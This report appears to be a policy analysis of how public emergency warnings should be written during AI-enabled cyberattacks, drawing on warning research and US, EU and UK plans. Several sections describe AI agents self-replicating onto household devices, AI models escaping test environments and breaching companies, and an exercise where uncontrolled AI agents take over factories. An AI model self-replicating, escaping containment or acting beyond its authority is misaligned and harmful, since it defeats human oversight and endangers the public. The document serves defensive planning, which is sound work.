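# What public emergency guidance should say during an AI-enabled cyber incident

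## What counts as an AI-enabled cyber incident and what the public needs from guidance

In public emergency guidance, authorities tell people what has happened, who is at risk and what each person should do. Governments have decades of practice with storms, floods and chemical spills. They have less experience with cyberattacks that affect people at home, and officials may have to give advice before they know what they are dealing with. Advising the public is even harder when AI systems carry out much of the attack.

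An AI-enabled cyber incident is a cyberattack, or an uncontrolled spread of software, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work. One example is an attack using the kind of software described in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). A person gives the software an objective, and it makes a plan, carries it out with hacking tools and uses the results to choose its next step, working on many targets at once. The definition excludes a scam email in which a criminal only used a chatbot to correct the spelling. Some cases will fall in between, and households and duty officers should not be expected to classify them. The definition applies whether or not a person is in charge, since the authorities may not know that when they have to address the public.

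Such attacks are recent. In November 2025, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) said the precise capabilities and timeline of AI systems that plan and carry out cyberattacks were still unknown. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using such systems against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure since at least October. Earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had reported responding to "numerous incidents" of this kind, though, as The Hacker News points out, it gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins. The FBI calls the technology "Super Intelligence", which the public could easily take for something much stranger than automated break-in software.

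A connected device is an everyday object that takes commands or sends data over a network, such as a router, camera, thermostat, car or insulin pump. CISA's *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), a guide for emergency managers produced with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, lists phones, security systems, heating and air conditioning, smart home devices and vehicle controls among the things a cyber incident can affect. A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical equipment, such as a water plant, vehicle or home battery. A car is both a connected device and a cyber-physical system, while a town's water pumps are a cyber-physical system that no householder owns or can switch off. An attacker who takes over a cyber-physical system can injure people by making equipment move, heat up or stop.

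### Three situations that call for different advice

An attacker may hijack a device only to use it against someone else. Criminals and states have long gathered hijacked routers and cameras into botnets, large groups of devices controlled by one attacker, and the owner of a hijacked camera may notice nothing. Guidance then asks people to do things that mostly benefit strangers, such as installing an update or replacing an old router, so it has to explain why they should bother.

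When a device endangers its owner, such as a car or heating system that is behaving strangely, the owner can already tell there is a problem. They need to know whether their make and model is affected, how to work it by hand, and whether it is safe to switch off. Switching off a medical device may well be unsafe.

In other cases a service stops while people's own devices work normally, so nothing they do to those devices will restore it. If the water is cut off, for example, they need to know where to get water, as well as how to pay for things and how to reach an ambulance if those services are also down. Recent attacks come closest to this situation. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), attackers in September 2026 were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed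 to the internet, in a campaign that affected energy, water and wastewater, food and chemical facilities, among others.

One device can create all of these problems. Suppose that in January an attacker takes over a popular make of internet-connected heating controller. The controllers send junk traffic to a hospital's website, and their owners notice nothing. The attacker then turns off the heating in some homes, including those of frail people. To contain the attack, the manufacturer shuts down the servers that the controllers depend on, and every customer loses the service, whether or not their controller was hijacked. Telling people "Disconnect your controller" would help the hospital, but it would do nothing for customers whose heating has already stopped, and it could leave others without heat if their boilers will not run without the controller.

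So a message that says only that a cyberattack is under way leaves out most of what readers need, including which of these problems affects them. Early on, the authorities may not know the cause. CISA's guide warns that emergency managers may be well into dealing with the consequences before they realise that the incident is a cyber one, since equipment failure, human error and natural hazards can produce the same outage. But the consequences are visible from the start, so it seems sensible to begin by telling people that the water may be unsafe or the heating may fail, and what to do that night.

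### What AI changes for whoever writes the guidance

The clearest change, seen in real attacks, is speed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in November 2026 that finding and exploiting a weakness, which once took days or weeks, can now take minutes. In a campaign that Microsoft described in October, a group aligned with the Chinese state sometimes went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. An agency that needs a day to clear a public statement is too slow to respond to such attacks. But CISA found, according to The Hacker News, that the tools change the tempo of attacks and not the techniques or the weaknesses targeted, so much of the standing advice about updates and passwords should still apply.

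These were attacks on organisations, though, and breaking into one organisation quickly is different from spreading quickly through millions of homes. The best evidence on homes suggests that the spread would be slow. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for the AI company Anthropic whether small AI models could install themselves on cheap household gadgets and copy themselves onward. They expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, for example, a thousand infected devices would become about a million in a month. That leaves time to write a careful message and correct it several times. The software would also be hard to eliminate, because there is no central point to shut off.

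The same experiments bear on how many kinds of device an attacker could reach at once. Conventional malware usually relies on flaws in particular products, so an authority can publish a list of affected products. An AI system could work out for itself how to handle unfamiliar devices. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a small model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In an earlier experiment, reported by Live Science, an AI-driven worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) was released into a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and other connected devices. The worm looked for weaknesses in each machine it encountered and had spread to roughly 62% of the network after a week.

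*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Even under those conditions, GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only tested model that anyone can download to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. The small models managed many of the individual steps but could not complete the full sequence. Anthropic expected them to catch up by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate.

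Kurtzer is right that none of this amounts to a worm spreading through household devices. The hardware result is also narrower than the headlines suggest, because getting a model to run on a device is a separate task from breaking into it. But it is enough to suggest that a published list of affected device models may be unreliable. Writers should have a version ready that describes devices by what they do, in case the list is wrong or does not exist. Expert opinion on the size of the danger is no firmer than the experiments. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. The sample was small, and GovAI stresses the uncertainty.

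Attackers can also see public guidance, and attacking software that can read and plan might adjust to it within minutes. The evidence for this comes from tests and exercises. The worm in the 2026 experiment chose its approach to suit each machine. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* describes a US Army exercise in which the imaginary enemy used AI to adapt its attacks to the Army's defences faster than a human defender could respond. It is a small inference from such cases that an attacker would read an official warning and change course. This favours instructions that still work when the attacker knows them, such as changing a default password.

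There is less dated evidence on convincing forgeries than one might expect. The Canadian centre's national threat assessment for 2025–2026 judged that AI is almost certainly improving the quality, scale and precision of malicious cyber activity. That judgement covers fake messages but does not single them out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already has a page on how to spot scammers who impersonate it. Forged alerts are older than these AI tools, and a technology that writes fluent official prose in any language is unlikely to make them rarer.

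It may also be unclear whether anyone is directing the attack. In the campaigns that the FBI and the Canadian centre describe, people still chose the targets and oversaw the operation, although the Canadian centre has not attributed the activity against Canadian organisations to any particular group. In July 2026, however, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as an inadvertent hack. No incident of that sort has yet spread through household devices. Officials have only rehearsed one, in exercises such as the one described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), where players faced a deadly attack on vehicles, robots, water and power without knowing who or what was behind it.

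Uncertainty about who or what is behind an attack matters less for the public than for generals, because households can take no-regret actions, steps worth taking whatever the cause, before the cause is known. But the uncertainty does limit what guidance should say. A first message that blames hackers, a foreign state or a runaway AI may need an embarrassing correction two days later, and the instructions rarely depend on who or what is responsible.

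### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other firms published an open letter warning of coming AI-enabled cyber threats, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. CBS News reported more than 100 signatories in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), and TechInformed later reported more than 150. OpenAI's published list includes AI developers as well as General Motors and the network equipment makers Cisco and Fortinet. The letter followed several incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and breached multiple organisations, according to Crellin's *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (2026).

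The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and said hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure were at risk. They asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. They asked security companies to test defences continuously against the strongest AI and share what they learn. They also called on governments to coordinate the response, pay for defence where essential services cannot afford it, and get capable defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local governments. They wanted AI companies to supply access, money and training.

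Many of the signatories sell the defensive tools that the letter recommends, so readers may discount it a little. The FBI and CISA warnings that followed in the autumn suggest that its prediction was sound. Official forecasts also agree with it. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 notice, predicts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The letter assigns work to organisations, security firms, governments and AI companies, but it contains nothing about what anyone should tell the public if the defences fail.

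### From detection to correction

A warning reaches the public through a chain of steps, each of which can fail separately. Someone has to detect the problem, which may mean connecting a hundred complaints about cold houses with a fault in one company's software. Someone with authority then has to decide that the public should hear about it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, which covers exercises run by the US research organisation RAND, reports that players who lacked agreed triggers spent their time debating what they were facing. Officials also have to draft the warning, which is faster if most of the text already exists, and send it, which may depend on the networks under attack. Sending the message doesn't guarantee that people receive it, and those who do must believe it, understand it and find the right button on the right device. Finally,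 the authority has to correct its mistakes and issue an all-clear, which ends an instruction and tells people what they may safely resume. This last step is easy to neglect, but a family that has unplugged its heating controller on official advice needs to know when it may plug it back in.

### Whether any government has yet done this

As of early December 2026, no government was known to have issued an emergency instruction to the general public about an AI-enabled attack on consumer devices, though one may exist in a country or language where it drew little notice. The warnings that did appear that autumn were written for other readers. The FBI's December announcement concerned attacks on organisations, and the Canadian advisory addressed organisations directly.

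The nearest real case involved human attackers. On 7 April 2026 the FBI, the US National Security Agency and partners from fifteen other countries published *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (FBI, 2026). Since at least 2024, Russian military intelligence had been taking over routers around the world, including ones in homes and small offices, and changing their settings to intercept passwords and emails. It compromised routers indiscriminately and then picked out the users who interested it, so many of the owners were not its intended targets. The NSA (2026) urged all device owners to act, and the joint announcement encouraged them to replace routers that the maker no longer supports, install the latest firmware (the router's built-in software), change default usernames and passwords, switch off remote management from the internet, and take browser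 certificate warnings seriously.

This advice is sound, and most of it would also apply to an AI-enabled attack. But it was not emergency guidance, because the authorities had already disrupted the network when they published it, and they set no deadline. Following the advice also takes some technical knowledge. The authorities did not explain how to check whether a router is still supported or where to find the remote management setting, and they asked people reporting a suspected intrusion to include the router's "DHCP configurations". These are the settings the router uses to assign network addresses, and most router owners have never looked at them.

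## How people turn a warning into action

Before changing a setting, people who saw the April 2026 router advice had to understand it, trust it, realize that it applied to their own router and decide that the job was worth the time. Researchers often describe these steps with the warning response model, which Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen set out in a 1990 review of research on public warnings. That research covered floods, storms, chemical leaks and similar dangers. The steps are general enough to apply to a cyberattack, though people may not move through them in the same way.

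### From receiving a message to acting on it

People first have to receive the message and read it. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, found signs that some people do not read a phone alert when it arrives. Their project at START, a US terrorism research consortium, combined eight experiments with focus groups, interviews and a telephone survey about a flood in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. According to *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), people who keep getting the same alerts may stop taking them in.

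Readers then have to understand the message. *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics* (Sutton, Fischer and Wood, 2021) says this means understanding what is happening, which people and places are at risk, what to do, by when and for how long. During the Boulder flood, loudspeakers along the creek told people to "proceed to higher ground". When Bean and colleagues asked people how far above the creek that meant, the answers ran from 0 to 500 feet, and 61% said ten feet or less. "Reset your router" is ambiguous too, since some owners will switch it off and on again while others will wipe its settings.

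People also have to believe that the danger is real and that the recommended action will reduce it. Whether they do depends heavily on who sent the message. In Denver, the START team showed focus groups fictional alerts about a radiation release. Most people who read the short versions found the Denver police more credible than the Department of Homeland Security, but one asked what the police could know about radiation. Another participant, who read a longer version, thought "they got hacked or something", which would be a reasonable suspicion during a real cyberattack.

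People personalise a warning when they conclude that it applies to them. In Boulder, 29% of those who received the phone alert thought it probably wasn't meant for them. The alert had little room to describe the location beyond the phrase "in this area". People who conclude they are at risk must then decide whether to act, and how.

Before acting on a warning, people spend time checking it with others and with other sources, often while still working out what it means. This is known as milling. Emergency managers do this too. In a START focus group, one said they would look for more information before taking shelter from radiation. Another said they would act at once on a warning about a flash flood or an active shooter, but would verify one about a hazard they didn't quite understand. Most people don't quite understand cyberattacks, so they are likely to verify a warning about one before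 acting.

In Boulder, 87% of alert recipients said they had checked local media and 70% said they had avoided flood areas. The alert doesn't explain all of this, because about a third of residents had been following the media before it arrived. How frightened people felt was unrelated to how quickly they acted.

Jeannette Sutton, who has led much of the recent work on the model, describes the whole process as a shift from a perception of safety to a perception of risk in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025). She also measures two beliefs that the original steps leave out. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an instruction, and response efficacy is the belief that carrying it out will help. Both come from protection motivation theory, which researchers have used to study health behaviour. A person may understand a warning, believe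 it and feel at risk, but still do nothing because they cannot find the setting they need to change.

Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's protective action decision model gives more weight to factors outside the message. Drawing on this model, Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023) note in *The Warning Lexicon* that people also decide by environmental cues, such as smoke, and social cues, such as neighbours loading their cars. In Lindell and Perry's model, people weigh the action as well as the threat, including the action's cost and the time and skill it needs, and practical obstacles can stop someone who has already decided to act. Cyber incidents provide few environmental or social cues. People can't see that a router has been hijacked the way they can see smoke, or watch their neighbours update theirs, so they depend more on the message.

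### The five elements of a warning

Mileti and Sorensen identified five kinds of content that make people more likely to protect themselves:

- the source, meaning who is sending the message
- the hazard and its consequences for people
- the location and the people at risk
- the time by which people should start and finish the action
- the protective action itself, which the research usually calls guidance

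PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* gives "Fire approaching. Evacuate now" as an example of an incomplete message. The fuller version names the fire department, the neighbourhood under threat, the highway to take and the road that fire has already blocked. US federal training now teaches the five elements of a complete message, but most alerts sent to American phones still omit at least one, according to *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2026).

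To find out which elements matter most, Bean and colleagues wrote a 1,380-character warning about a radiation release and made five more versions, each with one element missing. They divided 468 volunteers from an online panel among the six versions. The table gives the percentage of each group who scored above the median for all participants. A high milling score is bad because it means people expected to look for more information before acting.

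| Version | Understood what to do | Understood the risk | Personalised it | Expected to mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |
| No guidance | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |

Leaving out the guidance had by far the most harmful effect. Its standardised effect on understanding what to do was −0.48, where 0 means no effect and −1 means a perfect negative relationship. The effect on milling, or looking for more information before acting, was smaller, at 0.16. Leaving out the hazard made people less likely to understand the risk or to think that it concerned them. Leaving out the source, location or time made no reliable difference to any of these four outcomes, although the version without a source scored fairly well. That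 is a poor reason to send anonymous alerts during a cyberattack, when people have to tell official messages from forgeries.

*Content Mapping* repeated the exercise with two other hazards, a wildfire and a chemical release. Sutton and colleagues used seven versions of the message, comparing a complete alert with versions that lacked the source, the hazard and its impact, the location, the time or the guidance. The effect of an omission depended on both the missing element and the hazard. This is compatible with Mileti and Sorensen's conclusion that the same topics matter whatever the hazard, since all five elements can matter everywhere while their ranking changes. But the table above doesn't establish the ranking for a cyberattack, so it is safer to treat the five elements as a checklist than as a ranking.

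### Length and unfamiliar hazards

In 2013, US phone alerts could hold only 90 characters. To test the effect of longer alerts, Bean and colleagues showed 155 people in a California laboratory either a standard 90-character alert or a redesigned one of 90, 140 or 1,380 characters. Of those who read the longest message, 80% scored above the median for understanding, compared with 33% of those who read the standard alert. For milling (seeking more information before acting), 29% of the longest-message group scored above the median, compared with 54% of the standard-alert group. The standardised effects of the longest message were 0.42 on understanding, 0.25 on personalising (believing the warning applies to oneself) and −0.35 on milling.

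With about 40 people per version, these figures are rough. The START team also didn't consider 1,380 characters a special length, and thought the longer message worked because it had room to explain exactly what to do. The emergency managers in their focus group still preferred 140 characters, saying that people don't read. American phone alerts have allowed 360 characters since 2019, a length that none of these experiments tested.

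Three further experiments, with about 250 people each, compared warnings about radiation, an active shooter and a tsunami. When messages were 90 characters long, 51% of people warned of a tsunami scored above the median for understanding, compared with 28% of those warned of radiation. At 1,380 characters, the differences between hazards in understanding, personalising and milling were no longer statistically significant. Short messages seem to leave people relying on what they already believe about a hazard, and longer ones can correct those beliefs.

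Of the hazards in this research, radiation is probably the most similar to a cyberattack, because it is invisible and few people know what to do about it. If the comparison holds, a short alert about hijacked devices will work poorly by itself, and the authority needs a fuller explanation ready for people to find when the alert goes out.

### Instructions people think they can follow

Sutton and colleagues tested guidance more directly in the tornado study. They showed each of 273 university students either a real National Weather Service tweet about a tornado or one of three versions with instructions added to the text, the picture or both. The original gave the place, the expiry time and the possible damage, but no instructions. The students then watched a short video about cats, meant to distract them, before rating the warning on five-point scales.

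Average self-efficacy rose from 3.10 with the original version to between 4.05 and 4.28 with instructions. Response efficacy rose from 3.09 to between 3.95 and 4.18. The version people saw explained about 18% of the variation in self-efficacy and 14% in response efficacy, which are large effects for a few added words. Putting the instructions in the text or the picture made little difference.

Some of this gain came from how the questions were worded. One asked whether students could do "the actions described in the warning", and the original warning described none. The students also already knew about tornadoes, and most had been under a tornado warning before. Still, the distinction between the two kinds of efficacy is useful. Telling people to "install the update" does little for their self-efficacy unless they learn where to find it. Response efficacy is harder to raise when the update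 mostly protects strangers, as with a hijacked camera.

The added instructions had no effect on milling. That differs from the START results, perhaps because a student who has lived through tornado warnings has less to learn from an instruction than someone reading about radiation for the first time. Either way, authorities should expect people to check a warning before acting on it. In Boulder, people who received a message with a link began avoiding flood areas an average of about 112 minutes after the first alert, compared with 298 minutes for those who did not. Bean and colleagues do not treat this as proof that links make people act sooner. Some of their focus group participants worried that a link might carry a virus, and a cyberattack would surely make that worry more common.

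### The Warning Lexicon

An officer writing an alert at three in the morning can't be expected to remember all this. The Warning Lexicon provides ready-made sentences with blanks for the place, time and sender. Sutton and colleagues started with 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas and split them into statements about hazards and actions. Fifteen hazard specialists checked the content, and five specialists in communication and public health checked the language. They removed "stay away from sick people", for example, because it could stigmatise people and it's hard to tell who is sick. The lexicon covers 48 hazards, with 93 statements of impact and 112 protective actions.

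The Lexicon's developers have since tested its wording. Sutton reports an experiment with 973 New Yorkers that compared Lexicon messages with conventional ones, both complete and incomplete, for five hazards, including a blackout and a chemical release. The Lexicon wording improved people's understanding of the message, their belief in it and their confidence that they could do what it advised. It made no difference to whether they felt the message applied to them, decided what to do, thought the advised action would work or looked for more information. A second experiment, with 1,676 people in five other cities, also favoured the Lexicon.

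None of the 48 hazards is a cyber incident. The closest entries cover services that a cyberattack might interrupt. The 911 outage entry would work whatever the cause, because it warns of delays and gives another number to call or text. The blackout entry covers only planned outages and has no template for one that has already begun. The water failure template tells people to avoid the area and wait for instructions, which does little to help a household with no running water. No entry covers a hijacked device. Sutton and colleagues note that they have not tested the example templates with the public.

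The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) offers software that drafts alerts from this material. FEMA's *IPAWS Message Design Dashboard Now Available* describes content for more than 50 hazards, and the agency released a second version of the software in April 2025. An earlier description of such a tool, in Whole Community News (2024), lists geophysical, atmospheric, technological, law enforcement, public safety, public health and wildfire hazards, but no cyber category. The newer version may have added one, so an alerting officer should check before an incident and write any missing entries.

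### What the elements become in a cyber incident

Whoever writes those entries will find that the five elements still apply but that several are harder to fill in.

| Element | In a storm or fire | In a cyber incident | What the message can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A local agency that people know | The expertise may lie with a national cyber agency or a manufacturer, and people may suspect a forgery | A familiar public body, with its name in full |
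| Hazard and consequence | Something people can picture and often see | Invisible until a device or service fails | The effect on daily life, such as heating that may stop |
| Location | Towns, roads or a map | Perhaps a device model, a software version or one company's customers | How to tell whether one's own device is affected |
| Time | When the danger will arrive and pass | The start and end may both be unknown | When to act, and when to expect an update |
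| Protective action | Leave, take shelter or avoid an area | Steps that vary by device and may mainly protect other people | One manageable step, how to do it and what it achieves |

A vague name for a hazard leaves people to guess what the danger is. Sutton's *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message* describes an alert about "hazardous materials" from a wildfire near a marijuana farm, from which readers could suppose that the smoke would make them high. "Cyber incident" is even vaguer. Abbreviations cause similar trouble. One mother in the START focus groups thought "US DHS" looked like something printed on meat, and "CISA" is unlikely to be any clearer.

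Location may be the hardest element to adapt. Bean and colleagues found that a map helped people personalise a warning if it marked their own position as well as the danger zone. Of the people who saw this kind of map, 64% scored above the median for personalising, compared with 48% of those who saw no map and 43% of those whose map left out their position. A list of affected device models is like a map without the reader's position, because it shows what is at risk but leaves people to work out whether their own device is included. A photograph of the label on the underside of the router might help, though this is a guess based on research on maps.

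In the Boulder survey, information about when the flood would come was the only kind linked to avoiding flood areas sooner, but in a cyberattack the timing may be unknown. A START participant who disliked "warning expires" suggested "Update 9:00 pm" instead. That wording suits a cyber incident well because an authority can keep a promise about when it will send its next message even when it can't predict the attack.

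### How far the evidence reaches

None of these experiments used a cyberattack. A direct test would show people a warning about hijacked routers or cars and measure the same outcomes. Such tests may exist, but they are hard to find. The nearest research is *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019), a review of how people feel after an attack or online crime. It describes victims who felt anxious, angry and powerless, some of whom lost interest in new technology. Powerlessness is close to the opposite of self-efficacy, which suggests that clear instructions could matter even more, although the review doesn't show how people would respond to a warning.

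The experiments also measured what people thought or expected to do. *The Warning Lexicon* gives several reasons to be cautious about stated intentions: an imagined emergency lacks the cues of a real one, people overestimate how readily they would act, and a questionnaire cannot reproduce the obstacles they would meet. For example, someone can say they would replace an old router without having to buy or install a new one. The Boulder survey did ask about real behaviour, but the interviews took place about nine months after the flood and relied on people remembering what they had done and when.

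Natural hazards differ from cyberattacks in ways that could change the results. Someone driving away from a flood can see the water, already knows how to drive and is protecting themselves, while someone updating a camera may be using an unfamiliar menu to protect a stranger from a threat they can't see. The finding that people need to know what to do and why probably applies to cyberattacks, since it held for radiation too. The percentages don't apply, so an authority should not use them to predict how many households will comply.

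Compliance may be the wrong measure of a warning's effectiveness. Sutton, Kuligowski and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Disaster Warning Messages*, argue for testing whether people understand a warning and can make a decision, because the right action depends on their circumstances. For example, a person whose heating depends on a connected controller has good reason to hesitate before unplugging it. An agency could also test device instructions before an attack by giving a draft to a few dozen owners and watching whether they find the right button.

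## When to warn and how much to ask of the public

A well-tested message helps only if someone decides to send it. In a flood, that person can usually rely on a river gauge and an agreed water level. Governments also have scales for rating the severity of cyber incidents, but a high rating mainly leads officials to coordinate with each other and doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

### The American plan and its six levels

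CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* has been the United States' plan for large cyberattacks since 2016. Officials rate each incident from 0 to 5. Each level has a colour, which explains the title of Matthews's article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

| Level | Colour | What officials expect |
|---|---|---|
| 5, emergency | Black | An imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, national government or American lives |
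| 4, severe | Red | Probable significant harm to public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3, high | Orange | Probable demonstrable harm to any of these, or to public confidence |
| 2, medium | Yellow | Possible harm to any of these |
| 1, low | Green | Harm unlikely |
| 0 | White | An unconfirmed or trivial event |

An incident rated Level 3 or higher counts as "significant", and agencies may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to run the federal response. Under the 2016 plan, the federal cybersecurity centres agree on the rating. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision, would have the Cyber Response Group, a White House-led committee of the agencies concerned, decide the rating instead. The National Security Council would settle disagreements. Comments on the draft closed in February 2025,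 and no final version seems to have followed. Matthews still called it a draft in late 2026, so the 2016 plan presumably remains in force.

Neither text ties a level to a public warning. Under the draft, agencies and affected companies "should seek to align messaging as appropriate" when public messaging is necessary, but the draft gives no test for when it is. The 2016 plan lists public information and warning among its fourteen core capabilities. Officials are supposed to give people prompt, usable information through the national alert system, the media and social networks, with backups in case one fails, but the plan sets no trigger for doing so. The draft also covers only the cyber side of an incident and leaves harm to people and physical infrastructure to a separate coordination group, so two groups would have to agree on what to tell, for example, a family with no heating.

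A warning is worth sending if it lets somebody avoid harm. The severity levels rate harm to the nation, so they are arguably the wrong measure for deciding when to warn. An attack on a few hundred insulin pumps might rate only a 2, but the wearers would need to hear about it within minutes. A foreign intelligence service's theft of a government department's personnel files could rate a 4 even if the general public could do nothing in response.

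The activation scale that federal disaster officials use runs in the opposite direction from the cyber scale, so a cyber Level 5 corresponds to a disaster Level 1. Anyone reporting "a Level 1" to a county emergency manager should say which scale they mean.

### Advice for local emergency managers

In their 2023 guide for emergency managers, CISA and FEMA advise officials to first settle whether they may make the incident public, because some incidents are too sensitive to disclose. If they may, the message should go to the people the disruption could affect and focus on the services people will lose and what individuals can do immediately. Officials should not blame anyone until a qualified investigator has reached a definite conclusion and federal partners have given their views.

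In their guide, CISA and FEMA tell officials not to identify continuing weaknesses that other attackers could exploit, but a warning to owners of a heating controller has to name the controller. The sensible reading is that officials may name the product and the remedy while withholding details of the technical flaw, though this isn't explicit in the guide.

It is also unclear who should speak to the public. In the guide's tornado example, the emergency manager leads in telling the public about services and safety. In its examples of a contaminated water supply and a sabotaged electricity company, the emergency manager only supports public notification. Presumably the utility takes the lead, perhaps with the police, but a plan should specify this.

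In the water example, the utility warns the public at a good time, after it has measured the danger but before it has confirmed the cause. A customer calls to say that the tap water smells of bleach. An inspector measures the chlorine by hand and finds too much of it, although the control system shows normal settings. The utility's IT staff suspect an intruder but need time and outside help to prove it, and they don't want to tell the press or even their colleagues yet. The utility still tells customers not to drink the water, and adds that boiling won't make it safe.

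### Europe and Britain

The European Union adopted a blueprint for cyber crises in June 2025. It leaves public communication to each member state, though governments should coordinate as far as they can and use EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber crisis authorities, to share what they are telling the public. The network is due to agree a common severity scale by June 2027. The criteria include interrupted services, the number of organisations affected, and monetary, reputational and political damage. They do not include injuries or deaths, which is strange if the scale is to be used in deciding whether to warn people. In June 2026, more than 5,000 participants tested the blueprint for the first time by rehearsing a response to attacks on rail and shipping, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026).

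Britain's National Cyber Security Centre introduced six categories of incident in 2018. The worst, a national cyber emergency, involves sustained disruption to essential services or a threat to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. It brings in ministers through COBR, the government's crisis committee. As in America, the category mainly determines who responds.

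The British duty to warn comes from a separate law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which requires councils, emergency services and certain other bodies to maintain arrangements for warning and advising the public. These arrangements suit a local emergency such as a flood, but an attack on a thermostat sold all over the country has no obvious local responder. Neither the categories nor the Act specifies whether the cyber centre, a minister or the manufacturer should issue the first warning.

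### Should civilians destroy dangerous machines?

All these plans assume that officials can work out roughly what they are facing. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise couldn't work this out. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times in 2025 with 50 players in total, about two-thirds of them analysts and the rest current or former government officials. For two hours, the players played the US president's most senior security advisers.

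In the first turn, someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents acting without human control are responsible. The agents have spread through machines worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

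The players didn't know whether China or a runaway AI was behind the attack. Two of the four groups discussed the public. In the first turn they wanted to prevent panic, and by the second they were asking what people might do for themselves. Some players thought an attack on this scale might call for something like wartime civil defence, in which civilians could even destroy machines that posed a risk. Others objected that vigilantes could make the damage worse by wrecking systems needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the disagreement, but both agreed that the government would need effective messaging whatever it decided to ask.

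There is a reasonable case for asking the public to destroy infected machines. Players in all four exercises wanted to shut them down and thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because it was unclear how a shutdown would work on a compromised one. A person beside a machine can act at once, without a network, and shouldn't wait for a federal plan if, for example, a warehouse robot is crushing someone.

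But this argument only covers machines that are visibly dangerous. A hijacked router or camera looks normal, so civilians hunting for machines that "could pose a risk" would have to guess, and would probably destroy many healthy ones. Destroying only some of the infected devices wouldn't achieve much either. If infections doubled every few days, as Zhou and Freeman expect, destroying half of the infected devices in one weekend would set the spread back by a single doubling. People would also interpret the request in their own ways, as they did when loudspeakers in Boulder told them to go to higher ground. Someone who hears "disable dangerous robots" on the radio may think it covers a hospital's delivery robot, or a driverless taxi with a passenger inside. People could also be injured attacking a moving vehicle or puncturing a lithium battery. And unplugging a device, unlike smashing it, can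 be reversed if officials turn out to be wrong.

The objections to a general appeal are therefore stronger than the case for it. Guidance can still tell people to get away from a machine that is moving dangerously, and to stop it with its ordinary switch or plug if they can reach that safely. A government might also ask owners to shut down one named kind of machine that is injuring people, provided it has checked what else depends on those machines. It is hard to think of a case in which it should ask the public to smash machines.

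### Advice for the most exposed

The exercises RAND Europe reported in July 2026 were closer to that year's attacks. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty senior officials per session played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and the ministers could no longer solve the problem through one company.

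RAND reports that participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed more useful than broad warnings or silence. The most exposed probably include organisations such as hospitals as well as individuals. If attackers hijacked a model of heating controller, this approach would mean contacting its registered owners before warning everyone with a boiler. That works only if the manufacturer knows who its customers are and investigators have a reliable list of affected models. Otherwise, a broader warning would be needed.

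The scenario also gave the ministers a motive for keeping quiet. Their government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure, and they depended on the company's account of the risk. A real government could be in the same position with a national carmaker or telephone company. This is a good reason to agree in advance what should trigger a warning, and to give the decision to someone with no stake in the product.

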